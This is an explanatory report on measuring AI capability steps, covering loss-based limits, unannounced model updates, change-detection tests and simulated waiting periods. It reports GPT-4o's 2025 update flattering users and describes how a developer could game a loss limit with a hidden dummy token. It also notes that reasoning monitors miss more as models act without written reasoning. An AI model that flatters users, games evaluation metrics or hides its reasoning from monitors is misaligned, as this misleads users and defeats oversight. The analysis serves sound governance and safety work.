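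The standard Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of domains. Keeping the overall rate at 5 percent across ten domains means allowing each domain 0.5 percent, which requires a higher threshold for raising an alarm. The typical gain should be the median, because a large jump pulls up the mean.

| Domains tested | Alarm, in points above the typical gain | Chance of detecting a true excess of 10 points |
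|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 | 80% |
| 10 | 10.3 | 47% |
| 40 | 12.1 | 30% |

A 30-point jump is obvious in every row, but a developer who applies the correction across 40 domains would miss a 10-point excess 70 percent of the time. Missing a real jump is usually worse than running some unnecessary tests.

A second round of testing recovers most of the lost sensitivity. The developer first flags any domain that is 6.6 points above the typical gain, which falsely flags about 5 percent of domains, or two in 40. It then retests only the flagged domains with four times as many tasks, which halves the standard error to 2 points. If the threshold for the retest is 3.9 points, measurement error alone exceeds it 2.5 percent of the time. The chance of a false alarm in both rounds is then 0.125 percent per domain, or 5 percent across all 40, the same as with the single corrected test. But the chance of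 detecting a true 10-point excess rises from 30 percent to 80 percent. The retest has to use new tasks, because rerunning the old ones would repeat any error that came from an unlucky choice of tasks.

The correction is needed only when searching across domains for whichever stands out. Hacking was on the companies' lists of dangerous capabilities years before Mythos Preview, so a test of that domain alone doesn't need it. Even with the correction, the evidence is still fairly good. Given Epoch AI's interval, measurement error alone would put a model seven months ahead about 0.2 percent of the time. Correcting for ten domains raises that to 2 percent, and correcting for 40 raises it to 8 percent.

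## Pretraining loss compared with capability in developers' own records

A general index can hide a jump in one domain, but pretraining loss can hide a jump in nearly all of them because it is measured before RL and the other later stages of training. Companies rarely publish loss figures, but in late 2026 OpenAI and then Anthropic released them for several generations of their models, so outsiders can now compare loss with capability.

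### OpenAI's figures and the proposal for common limits

OpenAI reported log-perplexity, and *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate it. The model gives a probability to each token that actually comes next in a text, and log-perplexity is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities. If three tokens have probabilities of 90, 50 and 10 percent, the negative logarithms are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, and the log-perplexity is 1.03. The model's typical probability for the right token is then e^(−1.03), or about 36 percent.

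Pachocki published this figure on 22 November for 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured all of them on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. The table gives the levels listed in two news reports, overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and 杨's *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (2026). The middle column converts each level into a typical probability.

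| Log-perplexity | Probability of the right token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 and fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 and effective step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Transformative ability in hacking and advanced mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Further transformative abilities, not yet identified |

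Pachocki chose loss mainly because he thinks surprising new abilities have come mostly from better prediction. Loss would also keep its meaning if AI systems took over the design of new models, because it doesn't depend on who found an improvement. He thinks this could matter soon, and writes that a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the research. He published the figures even though competitors can see from them where OpenAI stands.

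Pachocki proposes common limits that would use "perplexity and other measurements", according to the passage that Davidmanheim quotes. His example of a milestone that would allow developers to cross a limit is a successor to the monitors that now read models' written reasoning. He does not set the first limit, but he wants developers to agree on how to evaluate models in the 0.68–0.70 range by the time anyone first uses one.

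He also concedes that loss has four weaknesses as a measure. Companies measure it on different data, so their figures are hard to compare. A loss value doesn't correspond to any task that a tester could check, and nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which value. Loss doesn't reflect progress made outside pretraining, since reasoning at length can greatly improve a model's answers without changing its loss. Finally, nobody knows the lowest loss that any model could reach.

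The unknown floor is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use loss to measure a step. By the scaling law described earlier, capability from pretraining depends on the avoidable loss, the part above the floor. Suppose a developer goes from 0.76 to 0.70, and the exponent *p* is 0.093, as in Gundlach and colleagues' small models. The equivalent increase in pretraining compute is

[(0.76 − *E*) / (0.70 − *E*)]^(1/0.093),

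where *E* is the floor.

| Assumed floor | Avoidable loss removed | Equivalent increase in pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 2.4× |
| 0.3 | 13% | 4.5× |
| 0.6 | 38% | About 160× |

The exponent for OpenAI's models on OpenAI's code is probably different, so these multiples are only illustrative. They still show that the same fall of 0.06 could be smaller than one of Anthropic's old fourfold steps or larger than three of them in succession. Limits spaced evenly in loss would therefore allow larger and larger steps as loss approached its floor.

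### Models with equal loss and unequal capability

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees several drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that large-scale RL greatly increased capability while hardly changing loss. As evidence, he compares loss with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

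| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly equal for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

Loss fell by 0.002 from GPT-4o to o3, while the index rose by 22 points. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, loss fell 14 times as much (0.028), but the index rose by only 10 points. Lorica (2026) also singles out GPT-4o and o3 in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

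If developers had agreed in 2024 not to go below a pretraining loss of 0.89, the limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 even though o1, a more capable model, was already on sale. It would have allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5. A gate at every five points of AECI would have triggered for all three models.

GPT-4.5 did not receive the reasoning training that o1 and o3 did. With that training it might have beaten o3, and its lower loss would then have reflected unused potential. The table includes no model with both GPT-4.5's loss and o3's training, so this remains possible. But a gate has to work for the systems that developers build, and OpenAI got its larger gain from the model it already had.

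GPT-4o and o3 are enough to disprove the claim that models with equal loss are about equally capable, and the Claude models show that OpenAI is not a special case. But seven models from two companies are too few to establish how much capability a given fall in loss usually brings, or whether RL will keep adding as much to an unchanged pretrained model. The companies also chose which figures to release, and Anthropic built the index that supports its argument.

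A larger sample comes from Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Ivanov took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, measured the loss of the pretrained model behind each, and fitted

ECI = *a* − *b* × loss + *c* × release date.

At constant loss, ECI rose by 6.9 points a year (95 percent interval 4.8 to 9.0), compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. About 52 percent of the progress (interval 35 to 75 percent) would therefore have happened without any fall in loss.

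The formula accounts for 90 percent of the variation in scores, so loss and release date together predict capability well. The coefficients are less certain than that figure suggests, because loss and release date tend to change together and the result changes more when Ivanov uses models from only one company. Still, this evidence is better than Kaplan's table for estimating how much progress a typical developer makes without lowering loss. If 5.6 ECI points correspond to a fourfold increase in pretraining compute, as in the earlier conversion, progress of 6.9 points a year would cross a fourfold gate about every ten months.

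### The break in early 2026

OpenAI's loss has recently fallen much faster than before. In METR's analysis of 24 November, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, excluding an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. METR now puts the speedup at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

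Loss fell unevenly across the models behind the earlier line. It fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and then by less than 0.01 between GPT-4 and o3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2's loss was still close to GPT-4's, almost three years after GPT-4. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model. The 13 points also provide less information than 13 independent pretraining runs would, since GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have practically the same loss.

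Some of the curve's shape may come from how OpenAI measured loss. Toby Ord has objected that OpenAI used a sample of code, while recent models train on more code than older ones did. Newer models could therefore improve more on this sample than on other text. OpenAI acknowledges that the sample is small. Mowshowitz doubts that the acceleration is an artefact, and Ivanov's results give his doubt some support. Among the open-weight models, loss on code correlated strongly with loss on web pages and on a third, mixed collection, and the estimate hardly changed with which collection was used.

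A more ordinary explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming together at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems with large training runs, applied two years of accumulated improvements, and then used its spare computing power for a few progressively larger runs. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but argues that METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

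The catch-up account implies a much lower underlying rate. Loss fell from 0.91 in March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, to about 0.76 by November 2026. That is an average of about 0.04 a year, roughly twice METR's earlier rate but a quarter of the recent one. The next year should help show which account is right. If loss keeps falling by 0.156 a year from 0.76, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in less than five months and 0.68 in a little over six. At 0.04 a year, reaching that range would take between one and a half and two years.

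Anthropic's loss curve only partly supports the idea that OpenAI's loss fell faster in 2026 because OpenAI was catching up after a stall. METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster that year, though less clearly, and that the difference may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was flat. OpenAI's stall can explain that difference, but not why Anthropic's loss also fell faster.

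It is also puzzling that capability indices show no break in February 2026, though they do show breaks at other times. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) looks at the companies separately and finds that the slope of OpenAI's ECI trend roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that both breaks are the same speed-up from large-scale RL, which Anthropic got later. Neither break coincided with the one in OpenAI's loss.

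METR's note of 5 December offers a possible explanation. Models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use additional output tokens, such as to reason or check their work. The ECI and METR's own index allow flexible token use, so they reflect both skills, while loss measures only the first. The balance between the two has changed over time in OpenAI's models. For example, if pretraining used to add 2 points a year to the index and better token use added 12, but they now add 9 and 5 respectively, loss would show a sharp break while the index kept rising by 14 points a year.

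METR presents this as a hypothesis in a note that has had less review than its reports. The hypothesis requires progress in using tokens to slow, by coincidence, at about the time that pretraining speeds up. The indices may also be slow to show a change. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-5.5 had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, so the largest falls in loss came with the GPT-6 models later in 2026, and an index has few results from those models.

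Limiting output tokens could test this explanation. If METR is right, scores without written reasoning should follow loss more closely than ordinary scores do. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence that they do. The post also finds that finished models can do more work without writing out their reasoning when the underlying pretrained model has lower loss. OpenAI has published the relationship between loss and the time horizon without written reasoning for its own models, and draganover asks other companies to do the same.

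### Objections to a limit on loss

Any common limit on loss has to account for differences between tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. If a tokenizer splits the same text into 30 percent more tokens and the model predicts the text equally well, the loss per token falls by a factor of 1.3. GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would then become 0.70, inside the range where Pachocki expects new transformative abilities.

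Several OpenAI employees replied that the post was not a specific proposal and that the adjustment is easy. The arithmetic is easy, since a tester can divide a text's total loss by its number of characters instead of tokens, and Ivanov made a similar correction. The same problem may affect OpenAI's own record, because GPT-4o's tokenizer has about twice as large a vocabulary as GPT-4's. A larger vocabulary usually means fewer tokens per text and so a higher loss per token. If OpenAI did not correct for this, its chart understates the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o.

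Differences in data are harder to remove. Each company measures loss on its own text, so one can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think that a third party could fairly easily assemble a shared test set. Its text would have to be new or secret, because models predict text much better after training on it. Ivanov dealt with this by using only text written after every model's training data ended.

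Deliberate manipulation is a more serious concern when a measure is used to set a limit than when it is used for research. Larsen and colleagues, writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, give the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, because it gives that text zero probability.

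A developer could raise a model's measured loss less conspicuously by training it to give 5.8 percent of its probability to a meaningless token that never occurs in real text. Because the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 100 percent, every real token would then get 94.2 percent of its former probability. Loss would rise by −ln(0.942), or 0.06, for example from 0.70 to 0.76. If the developer's software blocked the meaningless token whenever customers used the model, it would perform as well for them as before.

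An auditor with access to the model could spot this and recalculate the loss without the token. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and briefly train the model further to recover any ability the developer has hidden. They worry more about cases where it isn't clear whether a company is cheating. The company might switch to a training objective other than predicting the next token, or train on data that worsens its loss in a way that is hard to reverse. In a reply to another critic, Davidmanheim argues that the loss of a pretrained model is still harder to manipulate than most alternatives. This seems right if auditors have access to the model, but a company that reports its own loss could easily manipulate it.

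Kaplan's figures best support the objection that a limit on pretraining loss would redirect effort rather than stop it. Lorica summarises two of Anthropic's concerns: companies would have an incentive to get more out of RL, which has alignment problems of its own, and they could use the waiting time to find better training methods. OpenAI's record shows that a limit of 0.90 agreed in 2023, just below GPT-4's loss, would still have allowed both o1 and o3.

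If Ivanov's estimate held for the leading companies, capping pretraining loss would at most halve the speed of progress. The effect could be smaller, because the open-weight developers in the sample were free to improve pretraining and had no special reason to concentrate on RL. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. That system could then probably help build more capable ones without breaking the limit.

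Larsen and colleagues nevertheless favour the proposal, even in the simple form of not training models with lower loss for at least the next few months. They think there are already good reasons to slow down, so it doesn't matter that nobody knows exactly where the danger begins. Companies would keep discovering better pretraining methods before they could use them, and might later apply them all at once, but Larsen and colleagues expect the time gained to outweigh the faster progress afterwards. Companies could also amend a first standard when someone finds a loophole, and extend it to RL. Larsen and colleagues still prefer other ways of slowing development, and they want a third party to judge compliance, which Pachocki's post doesn't provide for.

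Kaplan's table is an argument against a limit on loss alone, and Pachocki asked for other measurements as well. With a capability index as the second measurement, the limit would have applied to both o3 and GPT-4.5. Loss is still useful alongside the index because, unlike the index, a developer can measure it before RL begins and stop there.

Loss may also be a better guide to how well people can supervise a model than to how capable it is. If lower loss lets a model do more without written reasoning, as draganover's evidence suggests, then monitors that read the reasoning will miss more of what the model does. Pachocki expects current auditing methods to get worse as loss falls, and his example of a milestone is a replacement for those monitors. A limit on loss would hold back the ability to work without written reasoning until the replacement existed. Companies would probably put more effort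 into RL in the meantime, but much of the gain would come from longer reasoning, which people can read. They could rely on it as long as the training doesn't teach models to write reasoning that doesn't match what they are doing.

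## Unannounced updates to deployed models

Compute totals, loss figures and capability scores describe a system at the time someone measured it. Developers keep changing their models after release, often under the same name, so a score published in March may not apply to the system people use in June.

### What can change behind one name

| Change | Does it change the weights? | Likely effect on capability |
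|---|---|---|
| New post-training | Yes | Gain or loss |
| Storing the weights less precisely to save money | Yes, by rounding them | Loss, often slight |
| A new system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's message) | No | Small, though behaviour may change a lot |
| A different thinking budget | No | Gain if larger, loss if smaller |
| New tools | No | Gain |
| Routing requests to another model | No, but a model with other weights answers | Gain or loss |
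| A fault in the serving software | No | Loss |

A system prompt can cause trouble by itself. In 2025, xAI's Grok had three incidents on the social network X in which users got a modified system prompt. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. In an example of routing, Together AI, a company that hosts open-weight models, redirected requests for a 7-billion-weight Mistral model to a newer one with 14 billion weights in January 2026. Together AI listed the change in a public log, but a customer's program that asked for the old model by name would have got the new one.

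Serving faults can make it look as if a scaling step has occurred. One bug affected Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September 2025, according to a status notice quoted by Willison (2025). *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bug affected 16 percent of requests at its peak. InfoQ (2025) reports that Anthropic traced that summer's complaints about Claude to three separate infrastructure bugs, none caused by heavy demand. Anyone who tested Claude during the fault and again after the repair might have measured a gain in capability, even though the model was the same.

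### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April 2025. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to post-training. OpenAI had combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of what ChatGPT remembered about each user, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The new reward probably increased the flattery further, because users' clicks sometimes favour agreeable answers.

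The update generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and no release test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the users' response was positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

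OpenAI had noticed a problem by Sunday 27 April and changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. People using "GPT-4o" therefore got three different versions in about five days.

OpenAI promised to let problems such as deception and sycophancy block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's impression rather than a score. It also planned to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a version before release. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and had not proactively announced it, so it promised to explain even small updates and their known limitations. It had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within a year, but it generally published system cards, which describe its safety testing, for "big new launches".

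The update mainly changed GPT-4o's behaviour. Nothing in OpenAI's accounts suggests that the model could suddenly do much more than before, so even a very sensitive capability gate would probably not have triggered. The episode still matters for a plan based on small steps, because a small step in capability made the earlier evidence about behaviour unreliable.

### The second Claude 3.5 Sonnet

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a more capable model of the same name, at the same price and speed. It announced the upgrade in *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), but anyone who knew only the name could not tell which model a result referred to. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* gives scores for both models.

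| Test | June 2024 version | October 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs to real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 33.4% | 49.0% |
| Anthropic's internal coding test | 64% | 78% |
| Customer service for an airline | 36.0% | 46.0% |
| Graduate-level science | 59.4% | 65.0% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 90.4% | 90.5% |
| Correct refusals of toxic requests | 96.4% | 89.2% |
| Wrong refusals of harmless requests | 11.0% | 5.3% |

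The upgrade greatly improved coding but barely changed the MMLU score, which was close to the maximum for both versions. The new version refused fewer requests of both kinds. It could also operate a computer by looking at the screen, though it completed only 14.9 percent of the tasks in one test, or 22 percent when allowed more steps. Both versions had the same knowledge cutoff, April 2024, and Anthropic later reported nearly equal pretraining loss and a gain of three AECI points.

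Anthropic's safety policy did not require a full evaluation of the new model, but in this case Anthropic still tested it for dangerous biological, hacking and autonomous abilities. The company found the model stronger in every domain but still within the existing safeguards. The American and British AI safety institutes also tested it before release.

### Early evidence of drift

Developers don't always give outsiders scores for both the old and new versions of a model. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) ran their own comparison of the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, which OpenAI offered separately to programmers. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from other whole numbers fell from 84 to 51 percent, and the share of generated programs that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 percent. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become less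 capable.

The essay *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected that the original test contained only primes. It tested 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version "composite", with neither really checking. It also pointed out that the coding score counted a program as a failure if the model had added any other text, and did not test whether the program was correct.

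The revised paper answers part of this criticism by testing equal numbers of primes and composites, and accuracy still falls from 84 to 51 percent. The disagreement may come from the two sides' choice of composites. The essay used composites with no factor below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites, including even numbers that the March version could identify at once. The June version had mostly stopped reasoning in writing, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to four. The revised programming results support the critics. With the extra text removed, the share of correct programs rose from 52 to 70 percent, although the score had seemed to collapse when that text was included.

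### Statistical tests for a changed model

Newer methods ask only whether two sets of answers come from the same model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect answers from a reference model and from the service they want to check. Let *s* be the average number of positions at which two answers to the same prompt contain the same token. The distance between the two sets is

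*s*(old, old) + *s*(new, new) − 2 × *s*(old, new).

If answers agree in 20 positions within each set but only 17 across the sets, the distance is 20 + 20 − 2 × 17 = 6. The tester then shuffles the answers between the sets many times. If shuffling rarely produces a distance of 6 or more, the models probably differ.

The test had a median 77.4 percent chance of detecting changes such as rounded weights or hidden watermarks, using 25 prompts and about ten answers to each. Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 services offering Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and found that 11 gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had released. Each check cost less than a dollar.

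Checking a model once this way is cheap, but checking it every hour is expensive. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues instead send a single letter, "x", and record the probabilities the model gives to the most likely next tokens. The probabilities vary between identical requests, so the test compares averages. It can detect a single step of fine-tuning, but only 23 percent of the services they could reach supplied the probabilities.

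The group's 2026 method needs only the model's output text. It searches for prompts on which two next tokens are almost exactly tied, so that the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other even when set to choose the most likely token. A tiny change in the weights breaks the tie, and the model then gives the same token every time. The method samples five such prompts three times each. With perfect ties and independent samples, an unchanged model would give three identical answers to any one prompt 25 percent of the time, but would do so for all five prompts only 0.1 percent of the time.

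| Test | Chance of ranking a changed model above an unchanged one | Yearly cost of hourly checks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra questions | 88% | $332 |
| Gao and colleagues' test | 67% | $146 |
| Token probabilities | 92% | $0.14 |
| Tied tokens | 90% | $2.20 |

Guessing would score 50 percent. The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices, and the last row comes from a somewhat different set of models and changes. An ordinary benchmark also detects many changes, but few outsiders will pay what it costs. One project ran a benchmark on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

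Both new methods flagged changes in real services. Over more than four months in 2025, the probability test flagged 37 suspected changes across 189 services, including one in Grok 4 and one in GPT-4o hosted on Microsoft's Azure. It flagged none in the 19 services that OpenAI ran itself. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to share details, though one of the latter, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. The tied-token method flagged 8 of 53 services in 23 days, and Together AI's log confirmed one of them.

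A host can also send only some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026) scores how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it, adjusts for settings that affect all the answers, and counts the answers that remain surprising. When a different model answered 10 percent of 200 requests, it detected the substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. It raised false alarms in at most 7 percent of checks on any of 26 honest services, for less than $0.16 per check. Its worst result is the most relevant to unannounced updates. In one setting, it never detected the substitution when the previous release of the same model answered 10 percent of requests, presumably because successive versions write alike. Full replacement is easier to detect. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) distinguished the models in 240 pairs, some from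 the same family, with 250 requests per check.

None of these tests shows whether a change made the model more capable. A harmless software update can set off the most sensitive ones, while the first-token test may miss a larger thinking budget or a new tool. The tests also examine only the API, and people using an app may get a different version or system prompt. Independent testers can best use them to decide when to rerun a proper capability test.

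### How small updates add up

Suppose a developer must run a full safety assessment when a new version scores five points higher on a capability index, and compares each version only with the previous one. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) gives a plausible size for a small update. Two of the unreleased models in METR's chart of Anthropic's progress appear to share a pretrained model with a public one, and they score within 1.6 to 1.7 points of it. The table uses 1.65 points per update and the earlier conversion of 5.6 points to a fourfold increase in pretraining compute.

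| Update | Gain over the previous version | Gain since the last full assessment | Equivalent increase in compute since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.5× |
| Second | 1.65 | 3.30 | 2.3× |
| Third | 1.65 | 4.95 | 3.4× |
| Fourth | 1.65 | 6.60 | 5.1× |

No single update comes near the gate, but the four together take the model well past it. If the frontier rises by 14 points a year, it takes about six months to gain that much. Measurement error makes the problem worse. If the standard error of the difference between two models is 2.6 points, a tester could hardly distinguish one update from no change, whereas the total gain from all four is 2.5 standard errors.

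The two Claude 3.5 Sonnet releases together raised the score on Anthropic's internal coding test from 38 to 78 percent in under eight months, without triggering a full evaluation. Updates can also come from different axes, such as more RL one month and a browser the next, and a developer that measures each change separately may never test the combination.

### Why developers want to update often

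The strictest policy would be a full assessment before every update. Developers have good reason to resist this, because frequent updates let them repair dangerous behaviour quickly. Between March and June 2023, for example, GPT-4 went from answering 78 percent of improper requests to answering 31 percent when users applied a well-known trick for evading its safeguards. Waiting months to release that improvement would have left the weakness open in the meantime.

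Developers also learn from how people use their models. OpenAI argues that real-world use exposes subtle problems that its tests miss, and Anthropic released its computer use feature while it was still unreliable, partly to get feedback. If every update needed weeks of testing, developers might combine four updates into a single step of 6.6 points and lose the advantages of small steps.

The argument depends on people noticing the failure and on the developer being able to reverse the update. Users could see flattery in their own conversations, but they would be much less likely to notice that a model had become better at designing an attack. A developer also can't recall weights that people have downloaded.

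### Three ways to catch accumulated change

The most direct remedy is to compare each version with the last one that had a full assessment, as Anthropic's earlier policy did. In the example, the fourth update triggers a full assessment, but the first three do not. This approach requires the developer to run at least a quick capability test on each update, with the thinking budget and tools that customers will get.

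Testing at fixed intervals doesn't depend on anyone noticing a change, but the right interval depends on the pace of progress. At 14 points a year, a five-point gain takes a little over four months. At the 29 points a year that dprkay uses for recent progress inside Anthropic, it takes about two months, and tests six months apart would allow a gain of 14.5 points between them.

A version log is the easiest remedy. *You've Changed* (2025) argues that providers should document every change so that customers can find the cause when their software starts behaving differently, and Willison (2023) complained during the GPT-4 dispute that the lack of release notes might be the bigger story. A useful log would give each version a distinct name, list changes to the weights, system prompt, thinking budget, tools and routing, and identify the last version with a full safety assessment. A log doesn't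 measure the size of a step, and a developer could leave changes out, but outsiders can use the statistical tests to catch some omissions at little expense.

The main rule should be to measure from the last full assessment, because this captures the size of the accumulated step. A fixed interval is a sensible backstop for gains that the quick tests miss, and outsiders can use the log to check that the developer followed both rules. None of these three measures would have stopped the GPT-4o update without a test for sycophancy, so the check on each new version has to cover behaviour as well as capability.

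## Modelled effects of limits on step size

A gate needs a trigger and a consequence. In the early company gates, the consequence was testing. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) includes a speed limit among five principles for American legislation. The limit would bar a company, for perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, from using a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of future ones (central passage quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

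Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on itself. The company may lengthen the wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). It announced the trial only on 30 November, so nobody has yet observed the effects of such a wait. The delays below come from simulations and rough estimates, and most of the rules are only proposals.

### Which models would have to wait

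In that passage, Amodei does not quantify "significantly greater". Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic's trial applies to each model that "advances the frontier", which is no more precise. If "frontier" means the best model from any company, a developer that has fallen behind could take a large step without having to wait.

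The threshold makes a large difference. If the frontier rises by 14 points a year on a capability index, the small updates from the last section, each worth 1.65 points, arrive about every 43 days.

| A model must wait if it is | First update that has to wait | Gain available without any wait |
|---|---|---|
| Better at all | First | None |
| 5 points above the last model to complete a wait | Fourth | 4.95 points |
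| 10 points above the last model to complete a wait | Seventh | 9.9 points |
| 5 points above the previous version | Never | Unlimited |

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a design that uses the safer baseline. The design covers a family of models as soon as any version is "substantially more capable" than the last model to complete its wait, but it doesn't define "substantially" numerically either. A developer that wrongly claims an exemption faces a penalty.

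Another option, a deployment lag, needs no threshold. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) defines it as a rule that AI research may use only models of at least a certain age, or newer models no more capable than the company's models of that age. With a 60-day lag and progress of 14 points a year, researchers would work with models about 2.3 points behind the newest. At 29 points a year, the figure dprkay uses for recent progress inside Anthropic, they would be about 4.8 points behind.

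All these rules apply to models. If a company built a much better scaffold around a model that had already completed its wait, or let that model think ten times as long, it could apparently use the improvement in research the same day.

### The simulated delays

Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model of how AI research might speed up as AI does more of it. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the project's latest version. ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence.)

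| Source | Limit | Milestone | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| Lifland | 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| Lifland | 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| Lifland | 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| Gould and Bostock | 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
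| Gould and Bostock | 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |

Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions. For the longer wait, he assumed that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, which he calls generous. With a five-point threshold, the first three updates in the example would go straight into research, so the delay should be shorter. The two analyses don't independently confirm each other, because any fault in their shared model would affect both.

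The delays are short because research continues during the wait. Gould and Bostock point out that a company can keep using its best deployed model, which is only slightly behind the new one. A simple calculation shows the effect. If research runs at speed *v* with the old model and *u* with the new one, a wait of *w* days sets the next model back by

*w* × (1 − *v*/*u*) days,

provided that the next model takes longer than *w* days to develop. A new model that speeds up research by 10 percent costs the company 5.5 days of progress during a 60-day wait, and one that doubles the speed costs it 30. The company would lose the full 60 days only if research stopped. The total delays in the simulations can exceed a single wait because one model after another has to wait, and each then arrives late to help with its successor.

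Amodei hoped in September that slowing down might give "an extra year or two". Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not. In their results, lengthening the wait from 14 to 60 days adds 89 days of delay, or about 1.9 days for each extra day of waiting. If that rate held for longer waits, which they may not have tested, a company would have to wait about six months each time to delay superintelligence by a year.

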